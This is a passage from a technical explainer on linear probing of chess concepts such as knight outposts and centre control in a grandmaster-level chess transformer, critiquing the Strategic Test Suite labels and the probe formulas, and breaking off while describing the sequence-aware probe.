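# Linear probing of human chess concepts across the layers of a chess-playing transformer

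## The chess terms, the network and the idea of a probe

A chess-playing transformer is a neural network of the same family as large language models, but trained on chess positions instead of prose. To turn a position into an evaluation, it computes a long series of intermediate numbers that nobody designed or can read directly. Linear probing is a way to look for human chess concepts in those numbers. A concept here is a category that chess players use to describe a position or a move, such as a knight outpost or control of the centre. The researcher picks a concept and fits a very simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from the numbers alone whether the concept is present. Because the network processes a position in successive stages, called layers, the researcher can repeat this at several layers and compare the results.

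Probes can test whether a human concept is detectable inside a chess network, and at which layer. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a grandmaster-strength network with 270 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Probes recognised concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, near the input, but with only 50 to 65% accuracy by layer 15, near the output.

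### The chess

A chessboard has eight columns, called files, lettered a to h from White's left, and eight rows, called ranks, numbered 1 to 8 from White's side. Each square is named by its file and rank. For example, White's king starts on e1. The four squares in the middle (d4, e4, d5 and e5) are called the centre. Players fight over the centre because most pieces reach more of the board from there. A knight has eight moves from e4 but only two from a corner.

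Pawns move straight ahead but capture one square diagonally forward, so a pawn guards the two squares diagonally in front of it. A friendly piece on one of those squares has pawn support, which means that if an opponent captures it, the pawn can recapture. Lomasov and colleagues describe a knight outpost as a knight deep in the opponent's position, firmly anchored by pawns. A textbook example is a white knight on d5 with a white pawn on e4, and the outpost is strongest when Black has no pawn left that could chase the knight away.

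Programs store a position as a line of text in Forsyth-Edwards Notation, or FEN. The starting position looks like this:

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`

The first block lists the ranks from the eighth down to the first. Lower-case letters are black pieces, capitals are white pieces (a knight is n because k is the king), and a digit is the number of empty squares in a row. Next, `w` means that it is White's turn, and `KQkq` means that both players may still castle in either direction, moving the king and a rook together. The dash means that no pawn can make the special capture called en passant. The last two numbers are the count of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move and the move number in the game. A move is written as just its starting square and its destination square, so `e2e4` moves the pawn in front of White's king two squares forward.

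An Elo rating measures a player's strength. It rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is a surprise. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives a range from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans. A 200-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 76%, but only among players who share a pool of opponents. The same player's ratings in different pools can differ by hundreds of points.

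Chess960, or Fischer Random chess, has the same board, pieces and goal as ordinary chess, but the pieces on White's back rank are shuffled before the game and Black's mirror them. The king must be between the two rooks, and the bishops must be on squares of opposite colours, which leaves 960 possible starting positions, including the ordinary one. Nobody can memorise openings for all of them, so the variant is useful for testing whether a chess program or player relies on memory.

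### From text to a win percentage

The network that Lomasov and colleagues probed comes from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, a Google DeepMind paper by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024). They tested how much of a search-based chess engine's ability to evaluate moves a network could learn without doing explicit search itself. They took 10 million games from Lichess, an online chess server, and had Stockfish 16, a very strong conventional engine, evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds each. This produced 15.3 billion pairs of position and move, each with a score.

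Stockfish scores in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, and a standard Lichess formula turns these into a win percentage:

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

A one-pawn advantage corresponds to 59%, and a three-pawn advantage to 75%. Training adjusted the network's parameters until its output was close to these percentages.

The starting position and the candidate move `e2e4`, written as text, are first converted into tokens, the units that a transformer processes. Ruoss and colleagues write every empty square as a dot, so the board always takes 64 characters, and they pad the other FEN fields to a constant length. They give the total as 77 tokens, but the field lengths in their appendix add up to 76, so the description leaves one out. The move is a single token after the position, its index in a sorted list of the 1,968 moves that the notation allows. That makes 78 tokens,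 but the network has 79 input slots, and the paper does not explain the extra one. It probably has nothing to do with the move, because the version of the network that takes a position without a move also has a spare slot.

Each token then becomes a vector of 1,024 numbers, which at first encodes only which symbol the token is and which slot it occupies. The vector for `e2e4` contains no information about the board until the layers bring it there.

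A layer does two things. The first is attention, in which each token's vector takes in information from the vectors of other tokens, with weights that the network computes anew for each input. Each layer of this network runs eight of these operations, called heads, in parallel. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) plots the attention weights of a different chess transformer. Most heads in that network follow the movement of some piece. For a given square, one head puts its weight on the squares a bishop's move away, and another on those a knight's move away. One head always attends to the opponent's queen.

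The second step is a small feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Each step computes a change and adds it to the vector rather than replacing it. Researchers call the resulting running total, which passes through the network from the first layer to the last, the residual stream. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation, and a probe takes activations as its input.

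Language models usually have a mask that stops each token from drawing on later ones. Ruoss and colleagues left the mask out, so attention runs in both directions. The token for `e2e4` can draw on all 64 squares, and the squares can draw on it. Even the activation for an empty corner square may therefore differ between candidate moves.

According to Lomasov and colleagues, the network takes its output from the last token, which they call the move token. After the final layer, the network converts this token's vector into 128 probabilities, one for each equal slice of the range from 0 to 100%. The estimated chance of winning after `e2e4` is the average of the slices, weighted by these probabilities. To choose a move, the surrounding program runs the network once for each legal move (20 times in the starting position) and plays the move with the highest estimate.

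Lomasov and colleagues instead describe the output as move probabilities. Ruoss and colleagues did train networks that take only a position and assign probabilities to all 1,968 moves, but those networks have 78 slots. The probing study reports 79 slots with the move appended, which fits only the win-percentage version. The last slot therefore receives a candidate move and yields an estimate of how good that move is. Comparing moves and checking that they are legal both happen outside the network. When Ruoss and colleagues had a win-percentage network rank all 1,968 moves, its top choice was legal on only 0.5% of ordinary test boards, because it had never been trained to evaluate illegal moves.

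The papers also differ on the network's depth. Ruoss and colleagues give their largest network 16 layers, while Lomasov and colleagues count 18, and neither paper explains the difference. Lomasov and colleagues may have counted the input vectors or some other stage as layers, but that is a guess. Both papers give a vector size of 1,024. The layer count matters a little because the probing study's deepest measurement is at layer 15, which is the last or second-to-last layer of a 16-layer network but has two or three layers after it in an 18-layer one.

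### How well it plays

The 270-million-parameter network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against humans in blitz, which is fast chess, and Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level. It reached 2299 against bots. They suggest several reasons for the gap of almost 600 points: unlike people, bots don't resign lost positions; the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale; and the network occasionally makes tactical blunders, which engines exploit more reliably than people do. Lomasov and colleagues quote a rating of 2750, which matches neither figure.

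The program around the network also helps it in two special situations. A FEN line contains no record of earlier positions, so the network cannot detect an approaching draw by repetition, and the program corrects for this. When the five best moves all score above 99%, the network tends to switch among them without finishing the game, so the program uses Stockfish to choose. The network's results on chess puzzles are a cleaner sign of its strength. It found the complete solution to 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.33% of which started from a position in the training data.

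It is less clear how well the network plays Chess960. Lomasov and colleagues write that its performance collapses, and cite Ruoss and colleagues for a drop towards amateur level. But Ruoss and colleagues ran their Chess960 test on a much smaller network, with 9 million parameters, whose rating fell from 2054 to 1539. Neither group reports a Chess960 rating for the larger network.

The nearest substitute is a network of about the same size that Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained on the same collection of games for *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. Their network predicts the best move directly and plays far weaker chess.

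| Network | Opponents on Lichess | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters, Ruoss and colleagues | humans | 2895 | no figure |
| 270 million parameters, Ruoss and colleagues | bots | 2299 | no figure |
| 9 million parameters, Ruoss and colleagues | almost all bots | 2054 | 1539 |
| 270 million parameters, Mészáros and colleagues | humans and bots | 1550 | 1571 |

The last row shows no collapse in Chess960, but Mészáros and colleagues also ran tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, in which their network came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. They explain the different results by saying that Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both games, whereas people rely on memorised patterns and openings and so, like the network, lose strength in Chess960. If that is right, the tournament is the fairer test, and it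 shows a real loss. The loss also extends beyond the first few moves, since in the Chess960 tournament a full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides before the network took over. These results don't establish how much the network in the probing study weakens in Chess960, but it is reasonable to expect some weakening.

Stronger chess transformers have appeared since. Monroe and colleagues built a network of 191 million parameters that uses one token per square and an attention mechanism suited to the geometry of the board. It is rated 2374 with a single pass per position and 2466 when it evaluates each legal move, compared with 2299 for the DeepMind network on the same scale. The same design added over 100 Elo points to Leela Chess Zero, an engine that uses search, and helped it beat Stockfish in the final of a major engine tournament.

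### What a probe does

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 5 carries information about knight outposts. They collect positions, some with an outpost and some without, and label each one. The network is frozen, meaning its parameters no longer change. The researcher gives it each position together with a move (Lomasov and colleagues use the move that the network rates highest) and records the activation of the move token at layer 5. This activation is a list of 1,024 numbers, which the researcher pairs with the position's yes-or-no label.

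A linear probe multiplies each of the 1,024 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the concept as present if the total is high enough. The researcher fits the probe on part of the collection by finding the weights that classify as many positions correctly as possible, then tests it on positions not used for fitting. The probe's accuracy is the share of test positions it classifies correctly. If half of the test positions contain an outpost, random guessing is right about 50% of the time, so an accuracy of 50 to 65% at layer 15 looks poor. Repeating the procedure at layers 2, 10 and 15, with new weights each time, gives a curve of accuracy against depth, called the concept's layer profile.

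*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026), a study of another chess-playing transformer, compares probing classifiers to an array of electrodes in a nervous system. The comparison is fair for recording, since an electrode picks up activity where it is placed, and a probe on the move token likewise misses whatever the network stores in the square tokens.

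The probe has to be simple for the result to mean much. The FEN text already determines where every knight and pawn stands, so a sufficiently powerful classifier could work out the outposts from the raw input without the network. A weighted sum can compute very little of this itself, so when it succeeds, it is mostly because the network's layers have put the information into a form that a weighted sum can pick up. If the probe fails, the information may be absent from that activation or present in a form too complicated for the probe.

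A probe also has no built-in knowledge of chess. It learns what counts as an outpost only from the labelled positions, so if the positions labelled as outposts share some other feature, the probe can just as easily use that feature.

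## What the expert labels say about a position

For standard chess, Lomasov and colleagues took their labels from the Strategic Test Suite (STS), 1,500 positions that two computer-chess enthusiasts compiled to test engines. For Chess960, they had experts label new positions. In both cases, a person picked a theme for each position. Researchers can also write a rule that computes the label from the board, or use a term from a conventional engine's evaluation function.

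### Themes, rules and engine terms

An expert can judge things that are hard to write down. A knight on d5 is worth little if Black can exchange it at once or if it has nothing to attack there, and a strong player sees this at a glance. But labeling positions by hand is slow, which keeps the collections small, and experts sometimes disagree. If an expert files each position under a single theme, the label also doesn't show whether other themes apply. A position may lack an outpost label only because nobody looked for an outpost.

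With a rule, a programmer writes the definition once and a computer applies it to as many positions as the researcher wants. A rule for White's knight outposts might have three conditions:

- The knight is on the fifth rank or beyond.
- A white pawn guards it.
- No black pawn can attack it, either now or by advancing along its file.

Such a rule applies the same test to every position, and it identifies positions without an outpost as precisely as those with one. Its weakness is that someone has to choose each condition. Without the second condition, a knight guarded only by a rook would also count. The third condition does not account for captures, which can move a pawn to a new file. The rule also does not distinguish a dominant knight on d5 from an idle one on a5. Centre control is even harder to define this way, because players use the phrase to mean occupying the central squares, attacking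 them, or being able to win an exchange of pieces there.

Engine terms come from evaluation functions that programmers wrote by hand. The Stockfish 12 release note describes the engine's classical evaluation as a function of chess concepts handcrafted by experts and tuned by testing. Researchers can use the value of one term as a label, and those who probed AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, took many of their concepts from Stockfish in this way. Because the value is a number, it can distinguish a slightly exposed king from a very exposed one. But developers keep whatever makes the engine stronger, so a term can end up measuring something different from what players mean by its name.

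In *Center Control*, a thread on the chess programming forum TalkChess, for example, Henk described a term in his engine Skipper that calculates which side would gain from a series of captures on each central square and adds up the results. Another programmer, Sven Schüle, replied with a counterexample in which Black has a queen on d4 and a pawn on c5, and White has a pawn on c3. Each side has one pawn covering d4, so they control it equally, but the calculation favours White because White can capture the queen.

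Henk also reported that Skipper scored very badly on the STS centre-control positions, and almost equally badly without its centre-control term. One weak engine isn't much evidence, but the term apparently had little to do with the STS theme of the same name.

### How the STS was made

According to jomega's Lichess blog post *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*, Dann Corbit and Swaminathan Natarajan began the suite around 2008. It has 15 themes with 100 positions each. Corbit and Natarajan explain on their website, Strategic Test Suite, that they wanted to test an engine's long-term understanding of strategy. They left out ordinary plans and kept only those that clearly improve the evaluation.

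Natarajan gives the most detailed account of the selection in his announcement of the third theme, *STS (v3.0)*, posted under his forum name, swami (2009). He chose about 190 positions, and Corbit cut them to 100 with the help of engines. Some came from annotated grandmaster games and most of the others from games between engines. Each position got nearly six hours of analysis. At least two top engines had to agree on the best move, and that move had to be better than the second-best by a significant margin, which he gives as 0.25 to 0.50 (presumably in pawns).

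Engines helped create the STS. In a second *Strategic Test Suite (STS)* post, jomega believes that people first found the moves through their own understanding and that engines then checked them. Later in the release discussion, *STS (v3.0)* (2009), one participant objected that the score of a listed answer kept falling as the engine searched deeper, and suspected that tactics were involved. The reply was that the suite is about strategic moves with long-term effects, and that several of them will have slightly negative scores after a long search.

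Each entry gives a position, the best move and usually a few alternatives with lower scores. In entry 11 of the knight theme, Nc8 earns 10 points, Bg8 and Kg8 earn 8 each, and Nd7 earns 4. The capital letter is the piece (N for knight, B for bishop, K for king) and the rest is the square it moves to. A pawn move has no capital, so b5 means a pawn moves to b5. Lomasov and colleagues don't mention these scores, and their study labels each position only by whether it belongs to a theme.

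Ferdinand Mosca later revised the suite, and the Chessprogramming wiki dates his new files to May 2015. Engines have become much stronger since the original selection, and when jomega gave Stockfish 14 three seconds per position, it chose a different move from the listed best move in 220 of the 1,500 positions. Stockfish may be wrong in some of those cases. In one position, it chose the listed move after 0.08 seconds, a different move after three seconds, and the listed move again in a deeper search.

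Longer analysis doesn't settle every case either. Schröder (2022), in *STS re-re-re-re-re-visited*, published two new versions of the suite, one graded with Stockfish 15 and one with Leela Chess Zero. In one position, Stockfish gives 10 points to a bishop capture on c5 and 4 to the quiet retreat Bc3, while Leela gives the retreat 10 and the capture 9. Schröder left users to decide which engine to trust. Ferdy's newer file, in *STS with pv?* (2024), awards points in proportion to the evaluations of the ten best moves. Lomasov and colleagues cite the suite with the date 2014, so they probably used an older edition.

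### The knight theme

Lomasov and colleagues kept six of the 15 themes:

- open files and diagonals
- knight outposts
- advancement of the f, g and h pawns
- advancement of the a, b and c pawns
- centre control
- pawn play in the centre

Two of these names describe something a player does (advancing a pawn) rather than something on the board. "Knight outposts", which sounds more like a feature of the board, is shortened from the original title, "Knight Outposts/Centralization/Repositioning". Under that title, swami lists three kinds of answer: knight moves that occupy or control the centre, knight moves that step back to find a better route, and knight moves that take control of weak squares in the opponent's position. Only the last kind is about outposts. All 100 listed best moves are knight moves.

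Number 71 is an ideal case, with White to move:

`r1b2rk1/pp3pp1/2np2qp/b1p1p3/2P1P3/2NPB1P1/PP3PBP/R2Q1RK1 w`

The best move is Nd5, which takes the knight from c3 to a textbook outpost. White's pawns on c4 and e4 guard d5. A black pawn could attack d5 only from c6 or e6, and Black's pawns on those files have already advanced to c5 and e5, so another pawn could reach c6 or e6 only by capturing. But in the position the network receives, the knight is still on c3 and d5 is empty, so the three-condition rule would find no outpost. One could defend the label as marking an outpost square that is ready for use, which is a feature of the board.

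That defence works less well for number 11, with Black to move:

`1r6/1q2b1k1/pn1pb3/B1p1p1pp/2P1Pp2/NP3P1P/1R2Q1PN/6K1 b`

Here the best move is Nc8, which takes the knight from b6 to Black's back rank. c8 is not an outpost, but the move may be the first step toward one on d4. Black's pawns on c5 and e5 guard d4, no white pawn can attack it any more, and the knight could get there from c8 through a7 and c6. The STS gives no continuations, so this is only a plausible reading, and even then the knight needs four moves to get from b6 to d4.

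Number 11 is not a freak. In 14 of the 100 answers the knight ends up on one of its own side's first two ranks. Four positions from the list, all with the same label, show how much the theme covers:

| Number | Best move | Knight on a pawn-guarded outpost afterwards? | Knight in the centre afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | White knight from c3 to d5 | yes | yes |
| 43 | Black knight from e5 to f3 | yes | no |
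| 2 | White knight from f3 to e5 | no, because no pawn guards e5 | yes |
| 11 | Black knight from b6 to c8 | no | no |

The best move in these positions is reliably a knight move. A probe could score well on this theme by detecting that alone, especially since the network's input includes a candidate move.

### Centre control and positions with two themes

*STS (v12.0)* (swami, 2010) defines its centre-control theme as placing a piece, usually a queen, rook, bishop or knight, in the centre during the middlegame to put pressure on the opponent or reach more squares. A position in which a bishop is about to move to d5 has this label. Pawn moves don't count, and the STS has a separate theme for pawn play in the centre. This definition is narrower than what most players mean by centre control, since the classic way to control the centre is with pawns on d4 and e4. A position in which White's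 pawns dominate the centre may therefore have no centre-control label.

Number 100 of this theme is an example of the latter, with White to move:

`r7/4kp2/3Rp2b/2p1P3/bp3P1P/rB2N3/P1P5/1K1R4 w`

The answer is Bd5, which puts the bishop where Black's pawn on e6 can capture it. From d5 the bishop attacks the rook on a8, and if the pawn captures, White's knight can recapture with check. The move fits the authors' wording, but it looks more like a short-term tactic than a way to gain lasting control of the centre. People also disagreed about the answer. Henk found that Stockfish 6 chose Nc4, worth only 2 points, while Schüle's copy of Stockfish found Bd5 very quickly. The replies to swami show that the engines forum members tried in 2010 found between 64 and 90 of the theme's 100 listed moves.

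The two themes also overlap heavily. Of the 100 answers in the knight theme, 49 put the knight on d4, e4, d5 or e5, which places a piece in the centre as the centre-control theme requires. A few of these 49 positions are endgames, which the centre-control definition excludes. Number 71 is one of the 49 and could have gone into either set of 100.

Position 2 comes close to fitting three themes. Its best move, Ne5, brings a knight to the centre. The pawn push b5 earns 9 points, one fewer than Ne5, and would fit the theme for advancing the a, b and c pawns. A slightly different engine evaluation could have put the same position under another theme.

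Lomasov and colleagues write that they "exclude overlapping concepts", which is probably why they dropped some of the 15 themes. They don't describe removing individual positions that fit two of the six remaining themes, which include the knight and centre-control themes.

### The Chess960 positions

No comparable suite existed for Chess960, so Lomasov and colleagues built one from 240 positions in high-level Chess960 games, 40 for each of the six concepts. Experts with Elo ratings above 2200, well above ordinary club level, annotated the positions, although the paper doesn't specify the rating pool. The researchers selected each position as a clear example of its concept and tried to match the complexity of the STS positions, but they don't explain how they measured it.

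Experts are less likely to disagree about clear examples, but choosing only these removes the borderline cases, so a probe that does well on this set may still fail on positions where a concept is only partly present. The paper doesn't mention an engine check like the one Corbit ran, or how far into a game the positions come. The stage of the game matters because the unusual piece placement in Chess960 is most visible early on and tends to disappear as the pieces move to better squares.

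It is also unclear whether the experts labelled moves or boards. In an appendix, Lomasov and colleagues show one outpost position from each dataset and describe the concept as knights already anchored deep in the opponent's position. If the experts worked from that description, they labelled a feature of the board, whereas the STS labels were based on the best move. A position with a white knight already secure on d5 would then count as an outpost in the Chess960 set, but would enter the STS theme only if the best move was another knight move. Probes trained on one set would do worse on the other even if the network represented both games the same way.

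### Negative examples and wrong labels

The paper gives neither the number of annotators nor a measure of how often they agreed, so readers can't tell how close a probe comes to expert performance. If two experts working separately would agree on only 85% of positions, a probe that matches one expert's labels 80% of the time would do nearly as well as the other expert. If they would agree on 99%, the same 80% would be a much weaker result.

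A probe also needs negative examples, positions without the concept. Lomasov and colleagues describe fitting their probes on pairs of positions, one with the concept and one without, but they don't say where the negative examples come from.

The simplest source of negatives would be the other five themes, which for centre control gives 500 positions from the STS. Of these, 49 would be the knight positions whose best move lands in the centre. As the authors' definition is worded, most of the 49 are positive examples, so a probe that correctly detected centre control in number 71 would be marked wrong. If half of the test positions were negatives of this kind, the overlap would make up to about 5% of all labels wrong. This would affect a good probe's measured accuracy but leave it well above chance.

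Negative examples from ordinary games would cause a different problem. The STS includes only positions with a clearly best move that isn't an obvious tactic, and most positions in ordinary games don't meet that standard. A probe could then separate STS positions from ordinary ones by detecting whether one move stands out, without any information about outposts or the centre.

The effect of random labelling errors is easy to calculate. If a probe is correct on a share *p* of positions, and a share *e* of the labels is wrong for reasons unrelated to the probe's own mistakes, the measured accuracy is

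p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a probe that is correct 90% of the time scores 82%, and one that is correct 60% of the time scores 58%. Random errors move every score towards 50% by the same proportion. Chess960 could therefore look harder than standard chess if its labels contained more of these errors. A fall in accuracy from one layer to the next must have another cause, because the researchers score every layer against the same labels.

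Errors that follow a pattern are harder to rule out. The overlap between the knight and centre-control themes follows one, since the best move in every disputed position puts a knight in the centre. At a layer where the move's destination is easy to read, a centre-control probe might classify all of these positions as positive, which would lower its score. At another layer, a probe with less information about the destination might have its score lowered less.

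The list also contains near-duplicates, which can inflate the probe's accuracy. Positions 42 and 43 of the knight theme come from the same game, one move apart, and so do positions 88 and 89. If a pair is split between the fitting and test sets, the probe is tested on a position nearly identical to one it was fitted on. Two such pairs in 100 positions can't raise the accuracy by much, but a careful split would keep positions from the same game together.

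## What it means for a concept to be linearly decodable

Even with perfect labels, a probe's accuracy shows only that some weighted sum of the values in an activation reproduces the labels to that degree. This is a narrower claim than "the network understands outposts". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a claim is well defined only when the researcher specifies the model, the place in the model, the concept with its labels, and the positions used for testing.

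For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe uses the activation r that a position produces at a chosen layer and token. The probe has a list of weights v and a single added number b, called the bias. It classifies the concept as present if the weighted sum v·r plus b is above zero, and absent otherwise. The concept is defined as linearly represented at that layer and token if some v and b make this rule wrong on at most a share ε of the positions. The researcher chooses ε. For example, ε = 0.2 requires an accuracy of at least 80%.

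The definition requires only that good weights exist. Fitting a probe is an attempt to find them from a limited number of examples. If the probe does well on a large set of new positions, good weights exist, but if it does badly, there may be none or the fitting may have missed them. The definition also depends on ε, since almost any concept would qualify under a lax tolerance. Under a stricter usage, a concept is linearly decodable only if a linear probe predicts it better than suitable baselines on positions the probe was not fitted to.

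### Present, decodable and used

A linear probe can fail to decode a concept even when the activation contains all the information needed to determine it. Suppose an activation holds two numbers about a bishop. The first is +1 if the bishop is on the a, c, e or g file and −1 otherwise. The second is +1 on odd-numbered ranks and −1 on even-numbered ranks. The bishop is on a dark square exactly when the two numbers are equal, as on a1 (+1, +1) and b2 (−1, −1).

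Plotted on a graph, the four combinations form the corners of a square, with the dark cases at two opposite corners and the light cases at the other two, so no straight line separates them. A linear probe gets at most three of the corners right, or 75% if all four are equally common. If a later layer also stores the product of the two numbers, which is +1 on dark squares and −1 on light ones, a probe that uses only the product is always right. Accuracy rises from 75% to 100%, although the activation contains no more information. If a still later layer dropped the product and kept the original two numbers, accuracy would fall back to 75% without any loss of information.

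Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Linear probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes trained to distinguish discs belonging to the player to move from the opponent's reached 99%. A disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, just as the colour of a bishop's square depends on both file and rank.

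Low probe accuracy shows only that a property is not linearly decodable at the point where the researcher took the activation, according to *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether language models have seen test questions in training. For the chess network, that point is usually one token out of 79. Researchers have often read low accuracy as a sign that the property is absent, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, points out.

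High probe accuracy also has limits as evidence. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen and Internò, 2026) notes that a sufficiently rich set of features allows a linear readout even if the features are random. The paper concerns vision models, but an activation with 1,024 values could likewise allow a decent outpost probe even if outposts account for very little of the variation in activations between positions. The decoded information can also be left over from earlier processing, and probing alone does not show whether the network depends on it, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

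### Logistic regression

Lomasov and colleagues fitted three kinds of probe. Their logistic regression is closest to the definition above, and a two-value activation is enough to show how it works. Let r = (2, −1), with weights v = (1.5, 0.5) and bias b = −2. The score is

1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 2 = 0.5

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, which is the probe's estimate of the probability that the concept is present. The score of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.62. This is above the probability threshold of 0.5, so the probe classifies the position as having an outpost. A second activation, (1, −1), has a score of −1 and a probability of 0.27, so the probe classifies it as having no outpost. The activations with a score of zero form a straight line, which is the boundary between the two classes. For activations with 1,024 values, the boundary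 is the equivalent flat surface in 1,024 dimensions.

To find the weights, Lomasov and colleagues minimise this loss:

L(v, b) = λ‖(v, b)‖₁ − (1/2B) Σᵢ [log σ(v·rᵢ⁺ + b) + log(1 − σ(v·rᵢ⁻ + b))]

The symbols have these meanings:

- rᵢ⁺ and rᵢ⁻ are the move token's activations for the i-th pair of positions, one with the concept and one without it.
- B is the number of pairs in a batch, the group of examples that the fitting program processes at once.
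- Σᵢ adds up the bracket over all the pairs in the batch, and log is the natural logarithm.
- ‖(v, b)‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all the weights and the bias.
- λ is a number the researcher chooses to set how heavily the L1 norm counts.

The part with the logarithms measures how badly the probabilities match the labels. If the first activation above comes from a position with an outpost and the second from one without, their losses are 0.47 and 0.31, which average 0.39. A confident mistake gives a much larger loss, such as 2.30 when the probe assigns a probability of 0.1 to an outpost that is present.

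The L1 norm in the example is 1.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 4, so λ = 0.01 adds 0.04 to the loss. This penalty pushes weights that contribute little to zero, which leaves a sparse probe that uses only some of the 1,024 values. Lomasov and colleagues don't report their λ.

The penalty strength λ affects comparisons between layers. If every activation value doubles, a probe can halve its weights and produce the same scores with half the penalty. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so activations may well be larger in late layers, and a fixed λ would then restrain the probes less there. Rescaling the activations or choosing λ separately for each layer would correct for this, but the study doesn't mention doing either.

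### The sparse concept vector

The second probe has weights but no bias. It adapts a method that Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed to find new chess concepts in AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. They look for the vector v with the smallest L1 norm that satisfies

v·r⁺ ≥ v·r⁻

for every pair of examples with and without the concept. The small norm reflects their view of a concept as a minimal unit of knowledge, with everything irrelevant removed. They assume that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

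Lomasov and colleagues replace the strict constraints with a loss that tolerates some violations:

L(v) = λ‖v‖₁ + (1/B) Σᵢ ReLU(v·rᵢ⁻ − v·rᵢ⁺)

ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. With the weights from the example, v·r is 2.5 for the first activation and 1 for the second. If only the first has the concept, the pair is in the right order and the penalty is ReLU(1 − 2.5) = 0. If only the second has it, the penalty is ReLU(2.5 − 1) = 1.5.

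Taken literally, both formulas have a useless solution in which every weight is zero. Every constraint then holds because 0 ≥ 0, and the L1 norm is as small as possible. In the version by Lomasov and colleagues, zero weights give a loss of zero, the lowest possible. A pair stops contributing to this loss as soon as the positive example is ahead by any amount, so the loss does not maximise the margin between the two scores, although they write that it does. A common remedy is to require a lead of at least 1. Both groups report scores that a zero vector could not produce, so their programs presumably include a margin, a fixed length for v or some other step missing from the formulas.

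Schut and colleagues also choose pairs differently. In their main method, they pair the line that AlphaZero's search prefers with a clearly worse line it explored from the same starting position. They also used this method for the STS, following each line for up to five positions. Subtracting v·r⁻ from v·r⁺ cancels most of what the two lines have in common, which may help explain why 10 to 25 examples were enough to get close to full accuracy.

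On held-out data, an average of 92% of the STS constraints held at AlphaZero's layer 19, the last layer before the network splits into separate branches for choosing moves and evaluating positions. A constraint holds when the vector puts a pair in the right order, so this result doesn't show that the vector can pick out knight positions from a mixed collection. A vector that only scored good continuations above bad ones would satisfy the constraints for every theme.

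Lomasov and colleagues instead pair a position that contains the concept with a different position that does not. Schut and colleagues used a similar method to check their approach on concepts visible in a single position, such as the presence of a queen.

### Ranking pairs and classifying positions

Lomasov and colleagues state that the other two probes predict a concept when the probability exceeds 0.5. They give no such rule for the concept vector, although they report its accuracy alongside the others. They may have counted the pairs that the vector put in the right order, as Schut and colleagues did in 2023, or chosen a threshold after fitting. A threshold of zero is also possible, since the journal version they cite, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), suggests requiring v·r ≥ 0 for positions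 with a labelled concept. The formulas in the paper don't show which rule they used, so checking would require the study's public code.

Ranking accuracy and classification accuracy can be very different for the same probe. Suppose a probe gives scores of 3 and 5 to two positions with a concept, and 1 and 4 to two positions without it. If the pairs are (3, 1) and (5, 4), the position with the concept scores higher in both, so the ranking accuracy is 100%. But the best possible classification accuracy with a single threshold is 75%. For example, a threshold of 2 misclassifies the position that scored 4, and a threshold of 4.5 misclassifies the one that scored 3. Ranking accuracy also depends on the pairing. If the same scores are paired as (3, 4) and (5, 1), it falls to 50%.

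Averaging over all possible pairs removes the effect of which examples happen to be paired, but ranking accuracy still tends to be higher than classification accuracy. Suppose the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and let d be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A threshold halfway between the averages classifies a fraction Φ(d/2) of examples correctly, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The difference between two randomly chosen scores, one from each class, has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, so a random pair is in the right order with probability Φ(d/√2). This is larger than Φ(d/2) whenever d is above zero.

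| Positions classified correctly | Random pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64% |
| 70% | 77% |
| 79.6% | 88% |
| 90% | 97% |

The fourth row uses the logistic probe's score for knight outposts in standard chess. The concept vector scored 83.6% on the same concept, about four points higher. If 83.6% is a ranking score, the same assumptions convert it to a classification accuracy of about 76%, which is lower than the logistic probe's. The conversion is only approximate because real scores need not follow normal distributions, but the four-point difference still can't be interpreted without knowing the scoring rule.

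This problem affects a decline across layers less, as long as the researchers used the same rule at every layer. The rule can still change how steep the decline looks. A fall from 79.6% to 60% in classification accuracy corresponds to a fall from 88% to 64% in ranking accuracy.

### The sequence-aware probe

The remaining probe reads all 79 tokens at a layer. Lomasov and colleagues arrange their activations in a table R with 79 rows and 1,024 columns and compute

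S(R) = σ(v₂·ReLU(Rᵀv₁ + b₁) + b₂)

Here v₁ contains one weight for each token. Rᵀ is the table with its rows and columns swapped, and Rᵀv₁ blends the 79 activations into a single list of 1,024 values. The probe adds a bias to each value (the list b₁), sets negative results to zero with the ReLU, and then scores the result with 1,024 weights v₂ and a final bias b₂. The loss has the same form as in logistic regression, with S(R) as the probability and all four sets of parameters in the penalty:

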